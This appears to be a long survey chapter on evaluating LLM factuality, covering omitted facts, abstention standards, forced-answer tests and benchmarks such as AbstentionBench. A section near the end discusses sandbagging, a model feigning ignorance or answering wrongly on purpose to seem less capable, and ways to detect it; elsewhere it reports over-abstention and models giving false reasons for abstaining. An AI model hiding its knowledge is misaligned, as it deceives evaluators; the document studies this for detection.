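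Jafari and colleagues tested six fairly old or small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1. The models were better at including the few most important facts than at covering the full list of facts, which suggests that some of what they leave out is minor. On biographies, precision was between 6% and 14% and recall between 3% and 11%. The low precision may partly reflect gaps in the retrieved documents, because the most common label for a claim in every test was "not supported" rather than "contradicted". Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do better on precision than on recall, but on LongFact, one of their three datasets, half of the models did better on recall.

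A simpler approach is to divide the facts into essential and non-essential ones. For the image questions in Google's FACTS suite, Cheng and colleagues had people write a list of both kinds for each question. A response passes if it includes the essential facts and contradicts nothing on the list, in the image or in common knowledge. It can therefore omit a non-essential fact and still pass, but it fails if it gets one wrong.

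One response described a mural of the first nine letters of the alphabet and included all four essential facts. It failed because it said the artist's signature was in white on the mural, when the name is in black below it. The response would apparently have passed if it had left out the signature. This incentive to omit seems right for a minor fact, since a reader who wants to know what the mural shows loses little without the signature.

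The judge model is a weak point because its estimates of how many essential facts a response included correlated at only 0.64 with human ratings. In that comparison, Cheng and colleagues set the pass mark at half of the essential facts, so a model could pass while leaving out several of them.

### Silent omissions, announced gaps and less specific claims

Recall penalizes a missing fact, but it ignores whether the response mentions that something is missing. A model that is unsure of Earhart's date of birth could write any of these:

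| Response | Precision | F1 at K = 3 | What the reader learns about the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She was an American aviator born on July 24, 1898." | 67% | 0.67 | Something false |
| "She was an American aviator." | 100% | 0.80 | Nothing |
| "She was an American aviator. I could not confirm her date of birth." | 100% | 0.80 | That it is missing |
| "She was an American aviator born in 1897." | 100% | 1.00 | The year |

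(The scores assume that the grader doesn't count "I could not confirm her date of birth" as a claim about Earhart.)

Neither measure distinguishes omitting a fact without comment from flagging it as unconfirmed. The difference matters because a reader can look up a date that is flagged but may not notice one that is missing.

*UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes omissions easier to score by naming the required facts in the question. For example, a model must write an introduction to *The Godfather* that includes the director, producer, cast, release date, running time, language and awards. The benchmark has about 4,000 of these questions, on films, people, companies, diseases and astronomical objects. The grader labels each required fact correct, incorrect or uncertain.

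Every required fact also has its own short question. The researchers ask a model that question five times, and if all five answers are wrong, they treat the fact as unknown to the model. They can then check whether the model's long answer expresses uncertainty about that fact.

The models almost never did this, even though the prompt told them to "express uncertainty for any aspect you are unsure about". Of the ten models, GPT-4 did best, flagging 6.0% of the facts it didn't know, and Llama-3-70B did worst, at 0.8%. Only 13.8% of the facts that GPT-4 flagged were unknown to it. The other published figures imply that about 15% of all the required facts were unknown to GPT-4, so it would have done about as well by flagging facts at random. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better.

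After training on long answers that expressed uncertainty, Llama-3-8B flagged 40.7% of the facts it didn't know, up from 1.1%. Judging from the figures, it also flagged about 17% of the facts it did know, up from about 1%. The share of known facts that it stated correctly fell from 81.6% to 57.6%. Yang and colleagues also report the share of all facts that the model handled well, either by stating a known fact correctly or by flagging an unknown one. This share barely changed, from 50.7% to 51.1%. Whether the trained model is better therefore depends on how much flagging an unknown fact matters compared with correctly stating a known one.

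UNCLE has no label for a required fact that the response never mentions. Because the questions name every required fact, a benchmark of this kind could easily add an "omitted" label and report these facts separately from those explicitly marked as unknown.

A model with partial knowledge can also make a claim less specific, just as it can give a coarse answer to a short question. Goren and colleagues call this selective abstraction. Their system splits a finished response into claims and has the model rate its confidence in each. For every claim rated below a chosen threshold, the model writes a series of vaguer versions, and the system keeps the most specific one that meets the threshold. If none does, the system deletes the claim. The model then rewrites the remaining claims as continuous text.

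To compare this with deletion, Goren and colleagues needed to measure how much information a vaguer claim retains. They count how many things of the same type the claim would fit:

information = 1 − log(number that fit the claim) ÷ log(number of that type)

Wikidata, a public database, listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Alan Turing was born in London" therefore scores about 0.39 and "Alan Turing was born in England" about 0.28. "Alan Turing is a person" scores zero because it fits everyone on the list. Under ordinary precision and F1 at K, each would count as one supported claim.

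A test of five models compared error rates at the same level of retained information. Compared with deleting doubtful claims, making them vaguer reduced a summary measure of error by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on LongFact. For GPT-5.2 on biographies, the reduction was 36%. People and judge models also generally preferred the vaguer responses to the originals, though the strength of that preference varied by model.

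The information measure doesn't account for what the reader needs. If a form requires a full date of birth, "1897" is no more useful than a blank. A less specific claim can also hide an omission, because "born in 1897" gives no sign that the model was unsure of the exact date. Goren and colleagues recommend telling users about such changes when errors would have serious consequences. A model could give the year and disclose its uncertainty by writing "born in 1897, though I could not confirm the exact date".

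### Rejecting answers that avoid the request

Scoring every fact requires a detailed list, and some benchmarks use a simpler check. FACTS Grounding (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, 2025) gives a model a document and a task it can complete using that document, such as writing a summary. Judge models mark the whole response accurate only if the document supports every claim that needs support.

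This rule strongly favours short answers, so a model could raise its score by writing very little. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being supported, a 5-claim response passes about 90% of the time, while a 40-claim response passes only about 45% of the time.

Jacovi and colleagues counter this with an eligibility check. The judge models also assess whether a response adequately addresses the request, and a response that doesn't counts as inaccurate, however well the document supports it. In one example, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The response that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is ineligible because it gives no reasons. In another, a user asks for the main causes of the Great Depression, and a response that calls it a difficult time with many causes is ineligible.

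The check catches answers with almost no content, but a yes-or-no verdict can't distinguish a response that barely qualifies from a thorough one. If a document gives four reasons for the fall in revenue and the judges accept a response with two, adding the others doesn't raise the score and creates two more chances to fail. Requiring responses to include every fact on a list of essential ones would fix this, but FACTS Grounding has 1,719 requests, so writing the lists would be a lot of work.

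### When omission is right

Leaving out a fact is an error in some tasks but not in others, and He et al. built a benchmark around this distinction. In each task, the model receives a list of claims and must write a text without adding any others. Some tasks, such as writing a biography from a carefully chosen list, require every claim, and the benchmark scores them with F1. In others, such as summarizing a news article, the model should select the relevant claims, and the benchmark scores only precision.

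A benchmark that scores only precision could give full marks to a one-claim summary. He and colleagues report that leading models hallucinated in over 70% of responses to the biography tasks, but they count any response with an F1 below 100% as hallucinated, even if it only omits one claim and invents nothing. A benchmark should report missing claims and invented claims separately, because they mislead readers in different ways.

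Whether an omission is right depends on how important the fact is and whether the model knows it:

| | The model knows the fact | The model doesn't know the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Essential to the request | State it | Announce the gap, or give a less specific claim and mention the doubt |
| Not essential | State it if there is room | Leave it out |

When a model lacks an unimportant fact, the best choice is to leave it out without comment. Yang and colleagues note that models often express uncertainty about minor details. Mentioning every such gap in a biography would be tedious and would make the important ones harder to notice. A word limit also changes which facts are essential, since a 25-word summary has to leave out facts that a full report should include.

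Evaluators can combine methods from the studies above to tell whether a model left out a fact it could have supplied. People can mark the essential facts in advance, as they did for Google's image questions. If a response omits one, evaluators can ask the model for that fact separately several times, as UNCLE does. If the model usually answers correctly, it should have included the fact in its response. If it keeps answering incorrectly, it was right to leave the fact out, but the response should have acknowledged the gap.

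UNCLE counts a model as knowing a fact if it is right once in five tries, which is a rough test of knowledge. Models also know different facts, so two models can leave out the same date when given the same request, yet one should have stated it and the other should have admitted that it didn't know.

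## When abstaining is correct: two meanings of "answerable"

Short questions raise the same problem as missing dates in a biography. Michio Sugeno's 2010 IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award is on public record, but a model may not have retained that fact. If asked who received the award, whether the model should reply "I don't know" depends on what "answerable" means. A question-based standard counts a question as answerable if an answer exists and can be found, so the model should name Sugeno. Under a model-based standard, the question is answerable only for models that know the answer, so this model is right to abstain.

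*Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention research by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines a separate function for each standard. The first, a(x), measures from 0 to 1 how far anyone could answer question x. The second, c(x, y), measures the model's confidence in its response y. In this framework, a system should abstain completely if either value is 0. For the award question, a(x) is 1 for every model, but c(x, y) is close to 0 for a model that has no information about who won.

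### Questions that nobody should answer

AbstentionBench uses the question-based standard. Kirichenko and colleagues drew on 20 datasets for more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention, and grouped them into six scenarios. The examples here are illustrations rather than questions from the benchmark:

| Scenario | Why the model should abstain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has documented an agreed answer | What did Julius Caesar dream on his tenth birthday? |
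| False premise | The question assumes something false | When did Barack Obama's third term begin? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Who is the British prime minister now? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal views | Is tea better than coffee? |
| Underspecified context | The accompanying text lacks a key detail | A word problem asks for the change from £10 but gives no price |
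| Underspecified intent | It is unclear what the user means | What is the legal drinking age? |

Some of these questions are better answered with a correction than with "I don't know." A user who asks about Obama's third term needs to hear that he had only two, and AbstentionBench's definition of abstention includes responses that point out such a problem.

The main advantage of question-based labels is that they are the same for every model, so researchers can compare models on one set of questions. The "stale" scenario is an exception because it depends on when a model's training data ends. Kirichenko and colleagues count a question as unanswerable if its answer has changed since the models' most recent cutoff. A newer model or one with a search engine might be able to answer it.

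The answer options can also make a question unanswerable. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) presents each multiple-choice question about Arctic science twice, always with an option to abstain. The first version includes the right answer, and the second replaces it with another wrong one. The model should answer the first and abstain on the second, even though the source paper answers the question in both cases. Pairing the versions reveals when a model abstains on everything. But a model can only detect that the right answer is missing if it can produce that answer or rule out the wrong ones. Abstaining on both versions would be reasonable for a model that can do neither.

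### How benchmarks grade an honest "I don't know"

The two standards give the same result when a question has no answer or has one the model has learned. They differ on documented facts the model hasn't learned, and benchmarks grade the same reply to questions about these facts differently.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, tested small open models on questions about historical events. Their rules for human raters accept an abstention only if the model could not have learned the answer from its training data, as with a question about an invented person. If the question is about a real fact from before the training cutoff, an abstention is incorrect. Here is how different schemes would treat "I don't know" as a reply to the award question, assuming that the model really doesn't know:

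| Scheme | Label |
|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues' rules for human raters | Incorrect |
| SimpleQA | Not attempted |
| AbstentionBench | An abstention where the model should have answered |
| A model-based standard | Correct |

SimpleQA's label is the most neutral, because it leaves the value of an abstention to the scoring rule.

Yu and colleagues' rule makes more sense given that they were measuring whether models can combine facts they have already shown they know. In one case, a model knew when penicillin was discovered and when the First World War ended, but abstained when asked which came first. Counting that as a failure is reasonable, but the rule would be harsh for factuality benchmarks in general, because a fact can predate a model's training cutoff without appearing in its training data. Yu and colleagues also prompted the models to reply "INSUFFICIENT_EVIDENCE" if they were genuinely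 uncertain. A model that followed this instruction when asked about a real fact would get the same mark as one that made up a date.

The automatic grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, didn't always follow the rule. It sometimes accepted an abstention on a real fact. In a sample of 50 questions about invented people and places, it also marked as incorrect 46 replies that the human annotator accepted, because it compared "INSUFFICIENT_EVIDENCE" with a fictional name in the answer key.

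Wu and colleagues reduce this problem by making "Sorry, I don't know" the reference answer for questions that call for abstention. They instruct the grader that a refusal "may be inappropriate abstention" if the reference is a concrete answer such as "wood". This works for question-based labels, but model-based labels differ from model to model, so they can't go in an answer key and researchers have to measure them separately.

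### Forcing an answer

The most direct way to find out whether a model knows something is to ask again and forbid it to abstain. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that does this in two passes. The model first answers a set of questions and may return "UNANSWERED". The researchers then repeat only the questions it declined, instruct it to always answer, and check the new answers against the reference answers. They define knowing as the ability to give a correct answer.

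Suppose a model abstains on 100 questions and gets 30 right when forced to answer. (This figure is realistic, since Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that one model's forced answers were right on 32% of the 483 questions it had declined.) Two very different models could produce this result. One might know 30 of the answers and have no chance on the rest, while the other might have a 30% chance on every question. The result alone therefore doesn't show that 30 abstentions were mistakes and 70 were justified.

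Whether the second model should have answered depends on the cost of an error. A scoring rule sets a threshold, the chance of being right above which answering pays. Here is how many of the 100 abstentions were mistakes at two thresholds:

| | Model knows 30 answers and has no chance on 70 | Model has a 30% chance on every question |
|---|---|---|
| Right on one forced try | 30 questions | About 30 questions |
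| Right on ten forced tries | 30 questions every time, 70 never | Most questions one to five times |
| Mistaken abstentions at a 75% threshold | 30 | 0 |
| Mistaken abstentions at a 25% threshold | 30 | 100 |

At the 75% threshold, a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 3. If the second model had answered all 100 questions, it would have scored about 30 − 210 = −180, so it was right to abstain every time, including on the 30 questions where its forced answer was correct. At the 25% threshold, an error loses a third of a point, and answering everything would have earned about 6.7 points, so all 100 abstentions were mistakes, including the 70 where its forced answer was wrong.

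A single forced answer therefore can't show whether a particular abstention was correct. Several tries give an estimate of the model's chance of being right, which the benchmark can compare with its threshold. Even ten tries give only a rough estimate. If the model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, it will get three or fewer right in about one in six sets of ten tries.

Without a stated threshold, researchers have to choose how often a model must be right to count as "knowing" an answer. UNCLE, the benchmark for long answers, counts a fact as known if at least one of five tries is right, while CircleClar requires at least nine of ten. A model with a 30% chance of being right on each try would pass the first test 83% of the time and the second about once in 7,000. Neither rule is wrong, but the first suits uses where a wrong answer does little harm, and the second suits uses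 where it does serious harm.

Single forced answers are more useful for judging a model's abstentions as a group. If the model gets 70% right on the questions it chooses to answer and 30% right when forced to answer the ones it declined, it is at least abstaining on the harder ones. Pan and colleagues use this comparison to define a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's chance of refusing a question and its chance of getting it wrong. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if refusals are unrelated to errors. The researchers can't observe either chance directly, so they count the right and wrong answers among the questions the model answered and among those it refused. They then estimate the correlation from these four counts by assuming a particular statistical relationship between the two chances.

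On questions drawn from Wikipedia, the index averaged 0.48 across five models. It fell to 0.32 when Pan and colleagues added an equal number of questions about documents that lacked the answer. This suggests that recognizing gaps in memory and recognizing an unanswerable question are partly separate abilities, so a benchmark that tests only one gives little information about the other.

### Lucky guesses and changed answers

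Guessing affects the forced-answer test most when there are few possible answers. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three recent models logic questions whose answer was either true or false. Adding an "Unknown" option led the models to abstain on 34.5% of the questions and lowered their accuracy by about 20 points. When Ling and colleagues asked the questions the models had abstained on again without that option, the models got about 66% right.

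Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could have answered these questions. The 66% figure is weaker evidence for this than it sounds, because random guessing would get 50%. If the models could answer some of the questions and guessed at random on the rest, they could answer only about 32%, because 32% plus half of the remaining 68% makes 66%. The result does show that the models could have answered some of the questions they abstained on. The options also matter a lot, since replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Triangular" had a similar effect. One model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

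In at least 94.6% of cases, the models' stated reason for abstaining, when asked, was that the question was unanswerable, not that they had failed to solve it. Every question had a definite answer, so this reason was false. A benchmark should therefore distinguish "I don't know", which can be honest even if the answer is well documented, from "this cannot be determined", which is wrong if an answer exists.

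The forced answer may also differ from the one the model would have given freely. Pan and colleagues try to limit this by changing only the instruction about abstaining and the worked examples between the two passes. Some of the examples show "UNANSWERED" in most versions of the first pass, but none do in the second.

Even modest changes in wording can alter a model's answers. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B 122 questions in three formats, having checked that it knew the individual facts needed for each:

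| Format | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Brief reasoning, then a tagged answer | 26.2% | 3.3% |
| Tagged answer only | 19.7% | 25.4% |
| Plain text | 15.6% | 45.9% |

Only 24 of the 122 questions got the same final response in all three formats. Some of the changes were between answering and abstaining. The questions also required multiple steps and the model usually got them wrong, so answers about single facts may well be more stable. But the forced-answer test depends on this kind of change to the prompt.

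Researchers can't observe the answer a model withheld, but they can estimate how much the forced prompt changes its answers. They could also use that prompt on the questions the model answered freely and count how often the answer stays the same. Pan and colleagues repeat only the declined questions, so their procedure doesn't include this check.

### Asking the model whether it knows

Forcing a model to answer each question several times takes a lot of compute and requires a reference answer for every question. Researchers have long looked for a way to estimate what a model knows without doing this. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced two such estimates. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to its own proposed answer being true. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model knows the answer, which an extra component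 trained for this purpose estimates before the model responds.

A simpler version of P(IK) asks the model whether it knows the answer and measures the probability it assigns to "yes". Another successor, APRICOT, trains a separate model to predict confidence from the text of the first model's responses.

These methods give each question a number that can easily be compared with a threshold. But the number is a prediction of how the model would do if it had to answer, so researchers still need some questions with known answers to check and correct it. Suppose a model gets 30% right on the questions where its P(IK) is 60%. With a threshold of 50%, the uncorrected figure would wrongly classify those questions as ones the model should answer.

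The estimates can also disagree. Pan and colleagues compared P(IK) and APRICOT on Qwen3-32B with repeated sampling, which asks the model each question many times and counts how often it answers instead of refusing. The three methods gave different results for how well calibrated the model was, and only repeated sampling showed that it was overconfident. Pan and colleagues argue that a good result from a separately trained predictor mainly reflects the predictor. Such a result may show that the model's responses contain information about what it knows, but not that the model uses that information when it decides whether to abstain. Estimates from such predictors are therefore better suited to filtering out doubtful answers than to grading a model's own decisions.

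A benchmark should also measure a model's confidence in a separate prompt that doesn't offer abstention. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured GPT-4o's confidence while the model had the option to abstain. This confidence predicted abstention so well that the threshold stated in the prompt added little to the prediction. The researchers conclude that the confidence reflected the decision to abstain rather than the belief that came before it, so using it to judge whether the abstention was justified would be circular.

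### Safety refusals and feigned ignorance

A model may also decline a question for reasons unrelated to what it knows. If a user asks for a private person's home address, the model might decline to answer, to protect that person's privacy, whether or not the address was in its training data. Wen and colleagues count this as abstention and account for it with a third function, h, which measures whether the question and response are consistent with human values.

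It is better for a factuality benchmark to keep safety and policy refusals separate from other abstentions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* argues that safety refusals belong in safety benchmarks because they would confound capability scores. Kirichenko and colleagues likewise focus on questions that have no definite answer, not on refusals based on policy, safety or copyright.

In the forced-answer test, Pan and colleagues count any failure to answer on the second pass as incorrect, because they don't expect refusals there. A model that refused to give the address both times would therefore appear not to know it, and its first refusal would look like a sensible response to ignorance. They caution that their index may not apply to safety refusals. A benchmark can avoid the problem by leaving out questions likely to trigger such refusals and giving any that still occur their own label. The wording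 won't always show which label applies, since "I can't help with that" could express either ignorance or a safety refusal.

Feigned ignorance differs from both because the model claims not to know an answer that it does know. It may do this because its training rewarded it for hiding what it knows about a topic, or to appear less capable in a test. An open safety refusal withholds the answer but doesn't misrepresent what the model knows.

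| Behaviour | Does the model know the answer? | What may happen when it is forced to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention for lack of knowledge | No, or not reliably | It is usually wrong |
| Safety refusal | Possibly | It refuses again, or gives the answer |
| Feigned ignorance | Yes | It gives the answer, or a deliberately wrong one |

A correct forced answer does not by itself show that a model was feigning ignorance when it abstained. The answer could be a lucky guess, or the model might have been too cautious without hiding anything. Wen and colleagues report that training models on examples of abstention can make them wrongly decline more questions, and Ling and colleagues got a similar effect just by adding an option.

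Wrong forced answers don't rule out feigning either, because a model that is hiding its knowledge can give wrong answers on purpose. On true-or-false questions, this can push its score below chance. A model that knows nothing should get about half right, and would get 35 or fewer right out of 100 less than 1% of the time. A score that low suggests the model has information about the right answers and is avoiding them, although a consistent misconception could have the same effect. Psychologists use similar tests to detect people who fake memory loss. A model could escape detection by answering at random.

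Asking the same questions while varying the model's incentive to hide what it knows would give better evidence of whether it is feigning ignorance. If a model answers reliably in ordinary conversation but claims ignorance when told that a high score will lead to restrictions on its use, it probably knows the answers. Labels such as "not attempted" can't show this because each describes a single response, and detecting feigned ignorance requires comparing responses under different incentives.

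## Precision and recall of abstention

With question-based labels, every question in a benchmark counts as either "should abstain" or "should answer". Combining the label with what the model did gives four possible outcomes:

| | Should abstain | Should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model abstained | A: justified abstention | B: over-abstention |
| Model answered | C: missed abstention | D: attempted answer |

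Four measures follow from these counts:

abstention precision = A ÷ (A + B)

abstention recall = A ÷ (A + C)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

over-abstention rate = B ÷ (B + D)

Precision is the share of the model's abstentions that were justified, and recall is the share of questions that required abstention on which the model abstained. The over-abstention rate is the share of answerable questions that the model declined to answer.

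Papers name these measures inconsistently. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) calls recall the "abstention rate", while *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* uses that name for the share of all responses that are abstentions. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* also uses the abbreviation OAR for the over-abstention rate, which should be low. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses OAR for the "overall abstention rate" on questions with missing information, which is recall and should be high.

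### How the mix of questions changes the scores

Suppose a model abstains on 80% of unanswerable questions and 10% of answerable ones. Here is how it would score on two benchmarks of 1,000 questions:

| | 200 unanswerable, 800 answerable | 800 unanswerable, 200 answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Justified abstentions (A) | 160 | 640 |
| Over-abstentions (B) | 80 | 20 |
| Missed abstentions (C) | 40 | 160 |
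| Attempted answers (D) | 720 | 180 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Over-abstention rate | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| F1 of a model that always abstains | 0.33 | 0.89 |

The model behaves the same way on both benchmarks, but its precision is much higher on the second because there are fewer answerable questions for it to decline. If u is the share of questions that are unanswerable, then:

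precision = recall × u ÷ (recall × u + over-abstention rate × (1 − u))

Recall and the over-abstention rate stay the same because each uses only one column of the first table.

On the second benchmark, a model that abstains on everything has a slightly higher F1 than this fairly good model. That happens whenever more than about 78% of the questions are unanswerable. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing u, the share of questions that are unanswerable. A useful baseline is the F1 of a model that always abstains, which is 2u ÷ (1 + u).

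Other single-number summaries also depend on the mix. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) uses abstain accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right. The model above would score 0.88 on the first benchmark and 0.82 on the second. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect decisions and about 0 for decisions unrelated to the labels, would be 0.66 and 0.59. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), an evaluation of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a Qwen model on questions with images, reports this coefficient along with separate accuracy figures for answerable and unanswerable questions. Unlike any single number, the separate figures show whether a model abstains too much or too little.

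A benchmark should therefore report the over-abstention rate beside precision and F1. It should also report accuracy on the questions answered, because precision, recall, F1 and the over-abstention rate don't depend on whether the answers are right. The model in the example would get the same four scores on the first benchmark whether 648 of its 720 answers were right or none were.

The accuracy figure should cover only answerable questions. *Answering the Wrong Question* and *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* both report "reliable accuracy", the number of correct answers divided by the number of answers given, including answers to questions the model should have declined. If the example model correctly answers 90% of the answerable questions it attempts, its reliable accuracy is 85% on the first benchmark and 48% on the second.

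### How AbstentionBench works

Kirichenko and colleagues presented AbstentionBench at NeurIPS 2025. To build it, they searched the literature on abstention and uncertainty, shortlisted 82 datasets and kept those in which a model should abstain on at least some questions. The final version has 20 datasets, 16 on general subjects and four on mathematics and science.

Some of the datasets already had "should abstain" labels. SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that the accompanying passage doesn't answer. One asks what a university holds every February, but the passage mentions events only in other months. For three mathematics and science datasets, Kirichenko and colleagues made unanswerable questions by deleting everything before the final question from each problem. One asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down a wall when it is 3 metres above the ground, without giving the ladder's length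 or any speed. The original questions stay in the benchmark as answerable controls.

Researchers compared the October and December 2024 versions of a current-events dataset to find questions whose answers had changed. Labels based on dates can be unfair to a model that infers or guesses the new answer. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tests newer models on questions whose answers come from pages published after a cutoff date. GPT-OSS 120B, whose training data ends before any of those pages appeared, still scored 19.8% accuracy on them. Under a "should abstain" label, each of its correct answers would count as a missed abstention.

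The opposite mistake is also possible. In *DeclineCraft*, 32.4% of responses to these questions denied the question's premise when the model had no search tool. Such a denial is false if the event asked about really happened, but AbstentionBench's grader would probably still count it as a successful abstention because it accepts any challenge to the premise, accurate or not.

Kirichenko and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, to identify abstentions. They labelled 300 responses by hand, using half to improve the grader and half to test it. The grader agreed with the human labels 88% of the time. Of the responses it labelled as abstentions, 86% were correct (precision), and it found 83% of all abstentions (recall). GPT-4o had higher precision (96%) but lower recall (77%), and its overall agreement was only a point higher, so the researchers chose the cheaper model.

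### What AbstentionBench found

Here are the average scores of nine of the 20 models:

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| o1 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 0.81 | 0.46 |
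| s1.1 32B | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Recall varied much more with the kind of question than with model size. The 405-billion-parameter Llama's recall was only 0.02 higher than the 8-billion-parameter one's. Llama 3.1 8B's recall was 0.91 on school mathematics problems with missing information, 0.53 on questions with a false premise and 0.38 on history questions. Recall therefore depends on which kinds of unanswerable questions a benchmark includes, but not on how many.

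Training two models to write out long reasoning before they answer made them more accurate but lowered their recall by an average of 24 points. Recall fell from 0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.46 for DeepSeek R1 Distill, its reasoning-trained version, and from 0.71 for Qwen2.5 32B to 0.43 for s1.1, its reasoning-trained version. Recall also fell on mathematics and science questions, the subjects that such training emphasizes.

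Letting s1.1 reason longer generally improved its accuracy but lowered its abstention recall or left it unchanged. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for giving definite answers. The evidence for this is fairly good because the models in each pair started from the same underlying model, but there are only two pairs. OpenAI's o1 also reasons before answering, and its recall was close to GPT-4o's. Changing o1's reasoning effort had no consistent effect.

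### What the high precision shows

Precision was close to 1 for most models on most datasets, so Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that models rarely over-abstain and based their comparisons on recall. Whether they are right depends partly on the benchmark's mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. They describe it as having over 35,000 unanswerable questions, but that number probably includes the answerable ones. The UK's AI Security Institute maintains a version with 39,558 questions of both kinds. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) drew up to 500 questions from each dataset while preserving its mix, and 44.7% of their sample was unanswerable.

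With that mix, a model that abstained at random would have a precision of about 0.45, and one that always abstained would have an F1 of 0.62. Precision close to 1 is therefore a real achievement and not a side effect of having too few answerable questions. To convert it into an over-abstention rate, rearrange the earlier formula:

over-abstention rate = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × u ÷ (1 − u)

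If GPT-4o's precision were 0.95, its recall of 0.69 would imply an over-abstention rate of about 3%. With the same precision and recall, the rate would be 33% on a benchmark where 90% of the questions are unanswerable. Readers have to do this conversion for each dataset because Kirichenko and colleagues released precision, recall and F1 but not labels for individual responses.

The grader is a bigger concern because its prompt includes the benchmark's own "should abstain" label. It also includes a warning that the label may be wrong and an instruction to rely mostly on other information, but the label could still sway a small model. If the label indicates that the model should answer, the grader might overlook an abstention, which would raise precision. If it indicates that the model should abstain, the grader might accept a vague answer as an abstention, which would raise recall.

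The published figures give some reason to suspect this. They imply that the grader mistook roughly 9% of real answers for abstentions in the hand-labelled sample. If it made the same mistake on 9% of answerable questions, a model with GPT-4o's recall that never over-abstained would have a measured precision of about 0.86. On most datasets, measured precision was higher than that, so the grader must have made this mistake less often on answerable questions. It may have relied on the label or erred mainly on unanswerable questions, where responses tend to be vaguer. Running the grader again without the label would show which explanation is right.

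The answerable questions also give models little reason to abstain. Many come with a passage that contains the answer, and Llama 3.3 70B got more than 97% right on two of the mathematics datasets. On the much harder SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini abstained on about half of the questions, and all of those abstentions would be over-abstentions under question-based labels. The high precision on AbstentionBench is good evidence that the tested models seldom declined easy questions, but it is little evidence of how they would behave on hard ones.

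Arora and colleagues ran into the same limitation with a model they trained to reply "I don't know" to problems it was unlikely to solve. They point out that AbstentionBench has no category for questions that are answerable but beyond the model's ability. When their model abstains on a very hard mathematics problem, as it was trained to do, the benchmark counts this as an error.

### The same question with and without its answer

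The answerable and unanswerable questions in a benchmark can differ in topic, length and difficulty. A model may therefore abstain more often on the unanswerable ones only because they are harder. ArcticAbstain, the benchmark in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, avoids this problem with its paired questions, which appear once with the right answer among the options and once without it.

Abstaining when the right answer is present is a false abstention, and choosing a wrong answer when the right one is absent is a false commitment. Since the question and the other options stay the same, the change in a model's abstention rate between the two versions measures the effect of removing the right answer. This change equals recall minus the over-abstention rate, so it is zero for a model that always abstains, never abstains or abstains at random.

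The benchmark has 194 questions. To make them, one language model picked out the main finding of an Arctic research paper and another wrote a question about it. Further automated checks kept a wrong answer only if the paper contradicted it. Eight recent models answered both versions three times, with reasoning effort set to high:

| Model | False abstention | False commitment | Rise in abstention when the right answer is removed | Right when it answered, with the right answer present |
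|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 25.9% | 11.1 points | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 49.0% | 2.5 points | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 52.5% | 6.2 points | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 53.1% | 10.8 points | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 89.7% | 3.9 points | 59% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 91.4% | 2.6 points | 60% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 97.9% | 1.9 points | 58% |
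| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 98.5% | 1.5 points | 52% |

(The last column is an estimate from the paper's other figures.)

The models differed far more in how often they abstained overall than in how much their abstention rose when the right answer was removed. Only the rises for ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 remained statistically significant after a correction for testing eight models. The paired version shows that Astra's recall of 74% is less impressive than it looks, because the model also abstained on 63% of the questions when the right answer was available.

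A model can have high precision and still rarely abstain when it should. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained when the right answer was present, so its precision was 1.0, but it abstained on only 1.5% of the questions without a right answer. F1 isn't much more informative. Astra had the highest F1 of the eight models, 0.62, but a model that always abstained would have scored 0.67. That model would also have got half of all decisions right, more than any of the eight except Astra.

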